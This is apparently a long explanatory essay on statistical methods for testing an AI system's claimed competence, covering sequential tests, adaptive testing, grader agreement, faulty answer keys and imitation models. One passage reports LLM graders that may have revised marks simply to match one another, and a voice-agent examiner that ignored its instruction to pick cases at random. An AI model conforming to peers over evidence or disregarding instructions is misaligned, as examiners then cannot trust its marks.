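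### Questions chosen against one model

Adversarially chosen questions are also a poor way to compare models. Suppose X and Y each get 10 of the same 100 questions wrong, and only 2 of their errors overlap. On the 10 questions that X got wrong, X scores zero and Y scores 80%. On the 10 that Y got wrong, the scores are reversed. The two models are equally accurate, but the apparent winner depends on which model's errors the examiner used to choose the questions.

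Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models. They used each model in turn as the "adversary" to filter four existing tests. For each adversary, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right, and gave the rest to all 18 models.

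Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder questions. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would get about a third. The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to another. Some of this was probably chance, since the scores were close together and near the level of guessing. But chance doesn't explain why models built on the same base as the adversary did especially badly. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparisons depended heavily on the most disputed answers.

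Newer searches show a milder version of the same pattern. Song and colleagues gave each model's hardest questions to the others and found that models from the same family tended to answer alike. Brown and colleagues found that questions aimed at a strong model usually troubled weaker ones too, so the difficulty of such questions is partly general. In forecasting, however, questions aimed at o1-mini were unusually easy for other models, including much weaker ones.

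Pooling the failures of X and Y would treat those two models equally, but it would still give an unfair advantage to a third model whose failures nobody had searched for. Testers can compare models more fairly by searching for each model's failures separately, with the same budget and the same question writer, and using the results only to choose fields. All the models then answer the same new questions in those fields, and no question is included because a particular model got it wrong.

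## How many questions does a claim of breadth need?

Suppose a developer claims that its system is expert in 40 fields. An examiner takes "expert" to mean getting fewer than 5% of the questions in a field wrong. She draws questions at random from a large pool for each field, because she can't estimate the system's error rate from questions chosen to make it fail.

### Fifty-nine right answers in a row

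A system with a 5% error rate in law has probability $0.95^n$ of answering $n$ random law questions correctly. This is 5.1% for 58 questions and 4.8% for 59. So 59 right answers in a row give the examiner 95% confidence that the error rate in law is below 5%. Testing all 40 fields this way takes $40\times 59=2{,}360$ questions.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on the error rate to be ruled out. Ruling out 20% takes 14 right answers per field, or 560 in all, while ruling out 1% takes 299 per field, or 11,960 in all.

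The test is also hard on good systems because it allows no mistakes. A system that errs on 1% of questions has about a 55% chance of getting 59 in a row right, and almost no chance of getting all 2,360 right. The examiner can allow some errors if she asks more questions. Asking 181 questions per field and allowing up to four errors gives her the same 95% confidence, but requires 7,240 questions for 40 fields. The system with a 1% error rate would then pass each field about 96% of the time.

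Testing only a few fields doesn't solve the problem. If one of the 40 fields is weak and the examiner picks five at random, she has a $5/40=12.5\%$ chance of including it. Even with four weak fields, she misses all of them 57% of the time.

When an examiner can ask only a few questions, it is better to spread them across many fields. Suppose a system claims competence in 40 fields but gets half the questions wrong in one of them, and the examiner has 40 questions. If she asks one in each field, she has a 50% chance of seeing an error in the weak field. If she asks eight in each of five fields picked at random, the chance is about 12%. But a single error doesn't show that a field is weak. If the system also gets 5% of questions wrong in the other 39 fields, it will make about two mistakes there on average, so the examiner needs a quick way to follow up each error.

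### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for factory quality control that decides after each observation whether to stop or continue. Here it compares two descriptions of the examinee: a competent system that gets 95% of the questions right and a fluent imitator that gets 75% right. The examiner starts at zero and changes the score after each answer:

$$\text{right: } +\ln\frac{0.95}{0.75}=+0.236,\qquad \text{wrong: } +\ln\frac{0.05}{0.25}=-1.609.$$

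If she accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a competent system and a 5% risk of accepting an imitator, the limits are $\pm\ln(0.95/0.05)=\pm 2.944$. She accepts the system when the score reaches the upper limit, rejects it at the lower limit, and otherwise asks another question. Thirteen right answers in a row are enough to accept, since $13\times 0.236=3.07$. A wrong answer lowers the score by almost as much as seven right answers raise it, so two wrong answers at the start are enough to reject.

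| Wrong answers so far | Right answers needed to accept | Reject if right answers are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | – |
| 1 | 20 | – |
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 33 | 7 |
| 4 | 40 | 14 |

The test takes an average of about 20 questions for the competent system and about 15 for the imitator. A test with a fixed number of questions would need 34 to keep both risks at 5%.

This test can accept a system after thirteen right answers in a row, far fewer than 59, because it has the easier task of distinguishing 95% accuracy from 75%. Thirteen right answers in a row only rule out error rates above about 21%, so acceptance doesn't confirm that the error rate is below 5%. A system that gets 87% right falls between the two levels, and the test is roughly as likely to accept it as to reject it.

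An examiner who wants an estimate instead of a verdict can use another stopping rule. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes sampling until the interval around the estimate is narrower than a width set beforehand. If accuracy is 90%, a margin of 5 percentage points either way requires about 140 questions per field.

### Forty chances to fail

Now suppose the system really is competent in all 40 fields, and the examiner runs a separate test in each with a 5% risk of false rejection. If the tests are independent, the probability that the system fails at least one is

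$$1-0.95^{40}=87\%.$$

In the sequential test above, scores usually overshoot the limits, which lowers the actual risk of false rejection to about 3% per field. Across 40 fields, the chance of at least one false rejection is still about 70%. A report that the system "failed in metallurgy" therefore means little if metallurgy was the only one of 40 tested fields that it failed.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 40 and allow a false rejection risk of 0.125% in each field. The total risk then can't exceed 5%, even if the tests are not independent. In the sequential test, the lower limit moves from −2.944 to −6.633, so rejecting the system at the start takes five wrong answers in a row. The test still accepts the system after thirteen right answers in a row. The correction mainly affects weak fields, which take about twice as many questions to reject.

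The examiner can instead retest each failed field with new questions and reject it only if the system fails again. A system that is competent in a field then fails both tests 0.25% of the time, which cuts the chance of at least one false rejection from 87% to about 10%. But an imitator also gets a second try, so its chance of being accepted rises from 5% to almost 10%.

Accepting the whole claim needs no such correction. If one field is weak, a tester wrongly accepts the claim only if that field passes its own test, and the risk of that is still 5%.

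### Choosing questions by difficulty

So far, every question in a field has counted equally. Item response theory, which designers of school and licensing exams use, gives each question its own properties. In the three-parameter version, an examinee with ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability

$$p_i(\theta)=c_i+\frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker examinees, and $c_i$ is the chance that a very weak examinee gets it right, for instance by guessing. The ability scale usually has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

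A question provides the most information when its result is hard to predict. With $c_i=0$, its information about ability is

$$I_i(\theta)=a_i^2\,p_i(\theta)\,\bigl(1-p_i(\theta)\bigr),$$

and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{\sum_i I_i}$. With $a_i=1$, reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 45 questions that the examinee has an even chance of answering, but 234 questions that it gets right 95% of the time. An adaptive test therefore estimates the examinee's ability after each answer and picks the next question to match.

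*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, ATLAS, built from the answers of more than 3,000 models to five benchmarks. ATLAS starts with an ability estimate of 0. It picks each new question at random from the five most informative ones left, to avoid always using the same few. It stops once the estimate's standard error is small enough, but never before 30 questions or after 500.

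Li and colleagues compared the results with each model's ability as estimated from the full question bank. These are the average errors on three multiple-choice benchmarks, with ATLAS set to stop at a standard error of 0.2:

| Benchmark | Error with 100 random questions | Error with ATLAS | Questions ATLAS used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.167 | 0.166 | 37 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.103 | 0.073 | 30 |
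| HellaSwag | 0.240 | 0.163 | 30 |

ATLAS reportedly needs up to 90% fewer questions than a full benchmark. A random sample is a better baseline for judging what the adaptive choice of questions contributes, and ATLAS matched or beat 100 random questions with about a third as many. That advantage mostly disappeared on these three benchmarks when the ability estimates were converted back into plain accuracy. ATLAS was then off by about 5 percentage points on WinoGrande and 2 on the other two, much the same as the random sample. An error of 5 points is too large to tell whether a system gets 3% or 8% of questions wrong.

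In a medical test, adaptive questioning also saved far more questions compared with the full question bank than compared with random selection. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used 2,815 private questions from a Chinese national exam, with difficulties estimated from more than 40,000 medical students. Across 38 models, the adaptive test needed 37 questions on average, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. In simulations, however, 58 adaptive questions were as precise as 89 random ones. Most of the reduction from 2,815 questions came from accepting a less precise estimate, and choosing questions adaptively saved a further third.

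The strongest models needed the most questions. OpenAI's o1 took 73 and got 90% of them right, about the same as on the full bank. A well-matched adaptive test would have given o1 questions it got right about half the time, but the bank had too few that were hard enough. The hardest question in the bank had a difficulty of 1.44, and o1's ability was 2.25. Stronger models would need harder questions to be written first.

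Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This is surprising because more than half of the neighbouring pairs were at most 0.05 apart in ability, while each adaptive estimate had a standard error of about 0.3. The order within such close pairs should be nearly random.

Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to answers with graded scores, such as summaries and translations. Their method stops testing two models once it can distinguish them at a chosen confidence level, and reports a tie if the budget runs out first. It used 2% of the questions. But calibrating the questions, which means estimating how difficult each one is, took 68 full runs of each benchmark, with 17 models at four settings each. The method therefore reduces total testing only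 after about 70 model evaluations. An examiner with one system to test would do more testing with it than without it, unless someone else had already calibrated the questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that a new benchmark may not have a calibrated question bank.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculations with 59 questions, the sequential test and item response theory all assume that each answer is independent of the others, given the examinee's ability. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when each task starts in a fresh session, but not in long conversations where earlier answers affect later ones (*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, 2025).

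Drilling down breaks the assumption on purpose. If a system has one wrong belief about a drug, two follow-up questions can both fail because of it, and two wrong answers at the start are enough for rejection in the sequential test. Suppose the examiner asks 60 questions in 12 chains of five, and the results within a chain have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard rule of thumb, they are worth only

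$$\frac{60}{1+(5-1)\times 0.5}=20$$

independent questions. Sixty right answers would then rule out error rates above about 14%, instead of 5%. Counting each chain as one result is a safe alternative.

Adaptive tests also require a known difficulty for each question. An examiner who writes questions during the conversation can only guess at it. Even measured difficulties go out of date. When Li and colleagues estimated difficulties from models released before May 2024 and tested later models, ATLAS's average error on a science benchmark was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. Difficulties measured on people may not apply to models either. Zheng and colleagues warn that a language model can answer complex medical questions and still miss basic facts that matter for safety.

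Going back to plain averages doesn't avoid the difficulty problem. In the simulations in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), they could rank systems badly when each system answered only some of the questions and the questions varied widely in difficulty.

A claim of breadth depends most on the assumption that one ability lies behind all the answers, which can fail even within a single subject. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that one common factor could explain 56% of the variation in models' answers in MMLU's college biology section, but only 26% in abstract algebra. A single ability is even less plausible across 40 fields. Even a strong common factor doesn't prove a shared skill, since *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that formatting and leaked test questions can also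 shape the results.

Filtering a question bank can hide isolated gaps in a system's competence. Before calibrating ATLAS, Li and colleagues removed questions that more than 95% of models got right and questions whose results had little correlation with the models' total scores. That makes sense for measuring general ability, but an otherwise strong system with an isolated gap might fail exactly the removed questions. Li and colleagues recommend setting quotas for each topic so that a shortened test still covers the whole subject.

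### Borrowing evidence from other fields

An examiner with ten questions per field can also use the results in other fields to improve each estimate. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimate the accuracy in field $g$ as

$$\hat\mu_g=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+A}\,f_g+\frac{A}{\sigma_g^2+A}\,Z_g.$$

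$Z_g$ is the observed accuracy in the field, $f_g$ is a prediction based on the other results, $\sigma_g^2$ is the sampling variance of $Z_g$, and $A$ measures how far fields typically differ from their predictions. With few questions, $\sigma_g^2$ is large and the estimate stays close to $f_g$, but it moves toward $Z_g$ as the number of questions grows. In tests with four small models, this method reduced the average squared error by about 30% compared with scoring each topic separately.

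Suppose the system in the running example is 95% accurate in 39 fields and 50% accurate in the fortieth. The average is 94%, which can serve as the prediction, and $A$ is about 0.005. In a typical field, pooling makes ten questions about as informative as twenty. In the weak field, suppose the system gets five of ten right. Then $\sigma_g^2=0.5\times 0.5/10=0.025$, and the field's own result has a weight of only one sixth:

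$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 94\%+\tfrac{1}{6}\times 50\%=87\%.$$

So the one field that refutes the claim looks only slightly below average. If that field had 100 questions and the same share of correct answers, its own result would get two thirds of the weight, but the estimate would still be 65%.

Other results show the same trade-off between precision and the risk of hiding a gap. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) predicted how models would do over 60 attempts from only five attempts at each task. On a set of science questions, pooling across tasks cut the error from 13.65 points to 1.42. But when the five attempts already covered the quantity being estimated, estimating each task separately did better on two of the three datasets. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that scores on a few benchmarks predict the rest fairly well, but less accurately for model families that weren't in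 the data, so pooling is risky for a new kind of system.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit this problem by pooling only within a domain, so results in Python can affect the estimate for C++ but results in law can't. A gap in C++ could still look smaller than it is because the system does well in Python. For the minimum claim, which requires every field to meet the standard, the examiner should also report the unpooled result for each field and retest fields where the two estimates differ a lot.

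### What 10, 100 and 1,000 questions can support

The table below uses the same 40 fields and 5% standard. For the average claim, the questions come at random from all 40 fields. For the expert claim, the system and a specialist in each field answer the same questions.

| Questions | Average claim | Minimum claim | Expert claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nine right answers put accuracy between about 60% and 98%. | Three errors in one field chosen beforehand refute the claim. No result can confirm it. | Only a large gap, such as ten right for the specialist and five for the system, is convincing. |
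| 100 | Ninety right answers put accuracy between about 83% and 94%. | One question per field, then sequential tests where errors appear, will find a single field with 50% accuracy a little under half the time. | In one field, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points either way. |
| 1,000 | Nine hundred right answers put accuracy between about 88% and 92%. | Sequential tests in all 40 fields can separate 95% accuracy from 75%. Confirming the 5% standard everywhere takes at least 2,360 questions. | In two fields, the examiner has a good chance of detecting a gap between 95% and 90%. |

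These figures apply only to the pools from which the examiner drew the questions. If the law pool contains no tax questions, even 1,000 right answers do not measure the system's competence in tax law. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that February 2026 guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark is meant to represent.

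The expert claim needs the most questions because the specialists' scores are uncertain too. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a specialist who scores 95% from a system that scores 90%, the examiner needs about 430 questions per field. Covering all 40 fields takes 17,200 questions, and a specialist has to answer each one as well.

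## Would another examiner reach the same verdict?

The sample sizes calculated so far account only for chance in which questions are drawn from the pool. A second examiner would also word her questions differently and ask them in another order. The examinee might answer the same question differently on another run, and another grader might mark the same answer differently. Medical schools have studied many of these differences in oral examinations of people, where a wrong verdict can put patients at risk.

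### Oral examinations of people

Trainee intensive-care specialists in Australia and New Zealand must sit two "Hot Cases". In each, the candidate spends ten minutes examining a real patient and ten minutes presenting the findings to two examiners and answering their questions. Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024) analysed 592 of these cases in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*. The two examiners' marks for the same case correlated at 0.91, but candidates' marks on their two cases correlated at only 0.30.

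Hoffman and colleagues split the variance in the marks by source. Differences between candidates accounted for 25%, and differences between cases, including how well a case happened to suit the candidate, for 63.4%. The strictness of examiners accounted for 3.5% and other error for 8.2%. The reliability coefficient is the share of variance in the final marks that comes from real differences between candidates. With $n$ cases and $m$ examiners per case, these figures give

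$$G=\frac{25}{25+\dfrac{63.4}{n}+\dfrac{11.7}{nm}}.$$

The real examination has two cases with two examiners each, so its coefficient is 0.42. High-stakes medical examinations are supposed to reach 0.8.

| Cases | One examiner per case | Two examiners per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

A second examiner adds very little reliability. Twelve cases with one examiner each are as reliable as eleven cases with two, and they need 12 examiner sittings instead of 22. However, the examiners discussed each case and could change their marks before recording them, so the correlation of 0.91 between their marks probably overstates how well they would agree independently.

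The coefficient is also roughly the correlation to expect if the same candidates sat the whole examination again with new cases and examiners. If the marks follow a bell curve and half the candidates pass, the chance that a candidate gets the same verdict both times is

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin G}{\pi}.$$

The chance that a second examiner would reach the same verdict is 64% for a coefficient of 0.42 and 80% for a coefficient of 0.8, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even if an examination met the usual standard of 0.8, a second examiner would change about one verdict in five, mostly for candidates near the pass mark.

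If language models' results depend on the topic as much as doctors' results depend on the patient, an examiner with a fixed budget should cover more topics before paying for more graders.

### What rubrics and training improve

In a traditional viva, the examiner chooses the questions and marks by overall impression, while in a structured viva, every candidate gets similar questions and the examiner follows a written rubric. *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* (Abuzied and Nabag, 2023) reviews 24 studies of structured vivas. One reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 for a structured viva and 0.50 for a traditional one. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the parts of one examination rank the candidates. An older study in the review found reliability of 0.7 to 0.8 with a structured rating procedure and 0.3 to 0.4 without one.

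A larger review of 102 studies by Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues (2026), *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, found that agreement between examiners improved from 0.49 to as much as 0.82 after training or standardisation. It reported that 6 to 10 cases or examiners were needed for a reliability of 0.80. Most of the studies came from a single institution or specialty, and other examinations have needed more cases or examiners. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* estimated that a surgical test would need fourteen stations to exceed a reliability of 0.8.

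A good rubric doesn't make an examination reliable. Vaughan, Orrock and Grace (2017), in *Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning*, tested 15 osteopathy students at five stations, each with its own patient history and its own examiner. The rubric had an alpha of 0.88, but the coefficient for the examination was 0.53, and reaching 0.80 would have taken 18 stations. Scores on a rubric's questions can easily be consistent with one another when one examiner gives them all during one conversation about one patient.

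Vaughan and colleagues couldn't tell a strict examiner from a difficult case because each examiner handled only one patient history. A test of an AI system has the same flaw if one specialist asks all the law questions and another asks all the medical ones. A low mark in law could mean that the system is weak in law or that the law examiner is strict.

A structured format may partly make up for a lack of specialist examiners. In *Assessment consistency in special care dentistry*, non-specialist examiners using such a format reliably distinguished performances that the researchers had set at different levels in advance. The researchers still warn that structure can't entirely replace knowledge of the subject.

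### The NYU Stern examinations

Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, automated both the questioning and the grading for a course on managing AI products at New York University's business school. A voice agent asked each student about decisions in the student's own project, then about a case study from the course. Three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) graded the transcript as follows:

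1. Each model gave five marks from 0 to 4, for skills such as framing a problem and designing an experiment, and quoted the transcript in support.
2. Each model received the other two models' marks, reasons and quotations, without their names, and could revise its own marks.
3. Claude combined everything into a final grade out of 20.

Thirty-six students took the examination in December 2025 and 37 in March 2026. The graders agreed much more often after reading each other's assessments.

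| | December, before → after | March, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All three marks identical | 29% → 74% | 49% → 86% |
| Marks at least 2 points apart | 11% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.65 → 0.90 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between graders, unlike Cronbach's alpha. It is 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.80.

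Gemini, the most lenient of the models, changed its December marks the most, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos take this as a sign of real revision. But the averages fit a simpler explanation just as well, that the models moved towards the middle without persuading each other. Gemini's average mark out of 20 went from 16.3 to 15.0, Claude's from 13.0 to 13.9 and GPT-5's from 13.7 to 14.0. The average of the three was 14.3 both before and after, and Gemini had started furthest from it.

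Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they can't rule out that graders changed their marks simply to match one another's, though they point to graders that cited specific evidence. In one examination, a grader lowered its mark after another pointed out that the student had never worked through the project's second-order effects. A better test would be to give a model the same evidence with altered marks and check whether its revisions follow the evidence or the marks.

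Until someone does that, the pre-discussion figures better indicate whether another grader would agree. Ipeirotis and Rizakos found that Gemini was still more lenient than Claude after the discussion, by 1.08 points in December and 0.38 in March. Leaving Gemini out would have raised the agreement, but they kept it because a lenient grader makes the stricter ones defend their deductions.

A person reviews an examination if Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one point out of 20, or if Gemini is more than two points from their midpoint. In March this happened for one student in 37. The rule can't catch a mistake that all three models make. The instructor also graded the December examinations and was about as lenient as Gemini, but accepted most of the stricter models' deductions after reading their evidence. This wasn't a blind comparison, and the instructor knew that the course had covered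 some topics too briefly.

The questioning caused more trouble than the grading. In December, 31% of the agent's question turns contained two or more questions, despite instructions to ask one at a time. A program that detected such turns and requested a new version cut the rate to 11% in March. When students asked the agent to repeat a question, it often reworded the question in a way that changed its meaning. It also interrupted students who paused to think.

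The agent was told to pick one of eight case studies at random, but it picked the one about the property company Zillow in 6 of 7 examinations. After the researchers removed that case, it picked predictive policing in 14 of the next 22. In March a random number generator chose the case instead, and no case came up more than 22% of the time. Since the case had such a large effect on the Hot Case marks, an examiner testing an AI system should also choose topics with a random number generator rather than a model.

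### When a model interviews another model

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o examine six models, all of them old by now. GPT-4o first altered a benchmark question, for example by changing "1.5 cups of flour" to "y cups". If the examinee got the question wrong, GPT-4o gave feedback without revealing the solution and let it try again. After this, it asked a follow-up question. These are some of the results on 500 mathematics problems:

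| Examinee | Original question | Altered question | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 45% | 30% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 25% | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 8% | 24% | 35% |

Qwen did better than Llama on the first attempt, but Llama was well ahead after two rounds of feedback. Two examiners who allowed different amounts of help would therefore rank these models differently.

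The models may have scored lower on the altered questions because they had memorised some of the originals. But a problem with an unknown quantity may also be harder, and GPT-4o marked the reasoning as well as the final answer. Kim and colleagues also tried the altered questions on two small models that they had fine-tuned without the test questions. Average scores still dropped, from 8% to 5% for one and from 8% to 2% for the other. Rewording a question may therefore change its difficulty, so an examiner who wants to compare systems should give them all the same wording.

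Kim and colleagues ran each interview setting five times to see how much the scores varied. On factual questions, the standard deviation fell from 2.4 points on the first attempt to 0.8 on the fifth. They conclude that the method is robust in most cases. But the models in this test scored close to 100% on factual questions after feedback, so their scores had little room to vary. On hard mathematics problems, the standard deviation rose from 5.3 points to 13.3. An examiner looking for the limits of a system will mostly ask hard questions, so a single interview is weak evidence of those limits.

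A model can get the same score twice while solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, on 48 research-level mathematics problems. It solved six problems each time, but only four of them in both runs. One run used the ChatGPT website and the other used Epoch's own software, so chance may not explain the whole difference. An examiner who saw only one run and concluded that the model couldn't solve the problems it missed would have been wrong about two of them.

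Kim and colleagues also looked for a bias towards long answers. When GPT-4o graded single answers to the factual questions, length and score correlated at 0.37, and the correlation weakened as the interviews went on. Longer answers may have been better, though, and scores close to the maximum would weaken any correlation. Grading a short and a long version of the same answer would test for this bias more directly.

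Four of the researchers checked the interviewer's work. They accepted 90% of GPT-4o's altered questions, 86% of its feedback and 94% of its follow-up questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 73%, 58% and 62%. GPT-4o sometimes criticised correct parts of an answer, or treated the reference solution as the only valid method.

These mistakes tended to occur in the same interviews. If mistakes in different rounds had been independent, the share of interviews with correct feedback throughout would have dropped by about 18% by the third round, but it dropped by only 4%. Using a different interviewer is therefore a better way to find an interviewer's mistakes than adding more rounds with the same one.

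### How 90% agreement can mean little

Newer model graders still disagree fairly often, including those of BullshitBench and DepthCharge. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement of two graders, $p_o$, with the agreement they would reach by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The correction matters most when nearly all the answers are right. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers:

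| | Grader B: right | Grader B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: right | 88 | 5 |
| Grader A: wrong | 5 | 2 |

The two graders agree on 90 of the 100 answers. But each marks 93 right, so they would agree on $0.93^2+0.07^2$, or about 87%, even if they marked at random in these proportions. Kappa is $(0.90-0.87)/(1-0.87)=0.23$, which is weak. If each had marked half of the answers right and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80.

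The low kappa reflects a real problem for an examiner who wants to follow up errors. Each grader reports seven errors, but only two of these are the same, so the choice of grader would largely decide which topics she examined next. Kappa also tends to fall as errors become rarer, even if the graders are just as careful. A report should therefore include all four counts, so readers can see whether a low kappa comes from careless grading or from a very accurate examinee.

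### Wrong answer keys

Graders can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they use the same faulty answer key. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Yet in June, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that an update had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

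Some of these errors were more serious than others. The month before, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. If every fatal error caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only about 67% on the old version.

Errors in an answer key matter more as examinees improve. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, and no examinee gives the same wrong answers.

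| Examinee's true accuracy | Real errors | Right answers marked wrong | Share of reported errors that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 30 | 7% |
| 98% | 20 | 49 | 71% |

The faulty key hardly matters for the weaker examinee, but it accounts for most of the errors reported for the stronger one. It also makes the test that requires 59 right answers in a row useless, because if 5% of the key is wrong, even a perfect system has only a 5% chance of passing. That error rate is realistic for machine-written questions like those of Huang and colleagues.

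When a strong examinee's answer differs from the key, the examiner should check the key before she counts an error. She should also check a random sample of the answers marked right. If she reviews only the failures, corrections can only raise the score, and any wrong answers that matched a faulty key will still count as correct.

Errors may also come from something other than the answer key. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded problems with two questions. The grading program for one was faulty, so Epoch could regrade the saved answers. The other question contained an error, so Epoch had to run the stronger models again.

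### What to record and what to publish

For someone else to repeat a probe, its record needs more than the date and the details of the examinee. It should also include:

- the full transcript of every session, including any that the examiner abandoned;
- the examiner's instructions, and how she chose the topics, the order and the follow-up questions;
- the grader's version and instructions, and each grader's marks before any discussion;
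- the answer key, its sources and any later corrections;
- the rule for the verdict, which the examiner should fix before the first question.

Small technical details can matter too. Epoch publishes the exact prompt for FrontierMath, the versions of the mathematical software that models can use, and the 30-second limit on each calculation.

The safest record of the grader versions is one that the system saves when it gives the mark. Ipeirotis and Rizakos took the March versions from the stored grades, but the December versions from the system's configuration. They list Claude Opus 4.6 for December, although Anthropic didn't release that model until February 2026. Either the listed models graded the transcripts later, or someone changed the configuration after the original grading.

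A complete public record makes a probe easier to check but harder to reuse, because the questions may end up in training data. Epoch has published only twelve FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems in the old version, and Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. There is no sign in these results that access helped, though the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

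Keeping the problems secret also prevents outside mathematicians from checking them for errors, which was a considerable drawback when so many were faulty. For a large, expensive question bank, a reasonable compromise is to publish a sample and let independent specialists check the rest in confidence.

An examiner can easily publish a short probe in full once it is over. The next examiner can regrade the transcripts to check the original grading, then write new questions by the same method to see whether the verdict holds.

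## Can questioning tell real competence from fluent imitation?

Two examiners can agree perfectly even when an examinee has fooled them both. To measure how often examiners are fooled, researchers need examinees whose competence they already know. Some researchers have trained models to imitate a stronger one. Others have created simulated students whose knowledge is limited to what their prompts contain, or recruited people to pretend to have experience they lack.

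### Models trained to sound like ChatGPT

In 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own copies. They used GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and trained them on up to 150 million tokens of data, much of it ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

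About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which system had written which. They judged about 70% of the copies' answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's, which is only slightly above the 67% expected from picking "better", "equal" or "worse" at random. But the workers weren't only guessing, since they gave higher marks to copies built on larger models.

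Tests with an answer key gave a different result. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%:

| Extra training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

Training on broad conversations made the models less accurate on Natural Questions and did not improve their results on the other benchmarks. Some of the drop may be due to format, because Natural Questions requires an exact short answer and these models had learned to chat, but there is no sign that they gained knowledge.

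The copies had certainly gained ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was a list 83% of the time. One question asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older way of training a system through rewards. The copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but got the content completely wrong. It claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE has no critic.

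A specialist could have exposed that answer by asking what the critic in REINFORCE does. The crowd workers couldn't ask anything, so the experiment shows that reading single answers is a poor test but doesn't evaluate questioning. GPT-4's judgments followed the same trends as the crowd's but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

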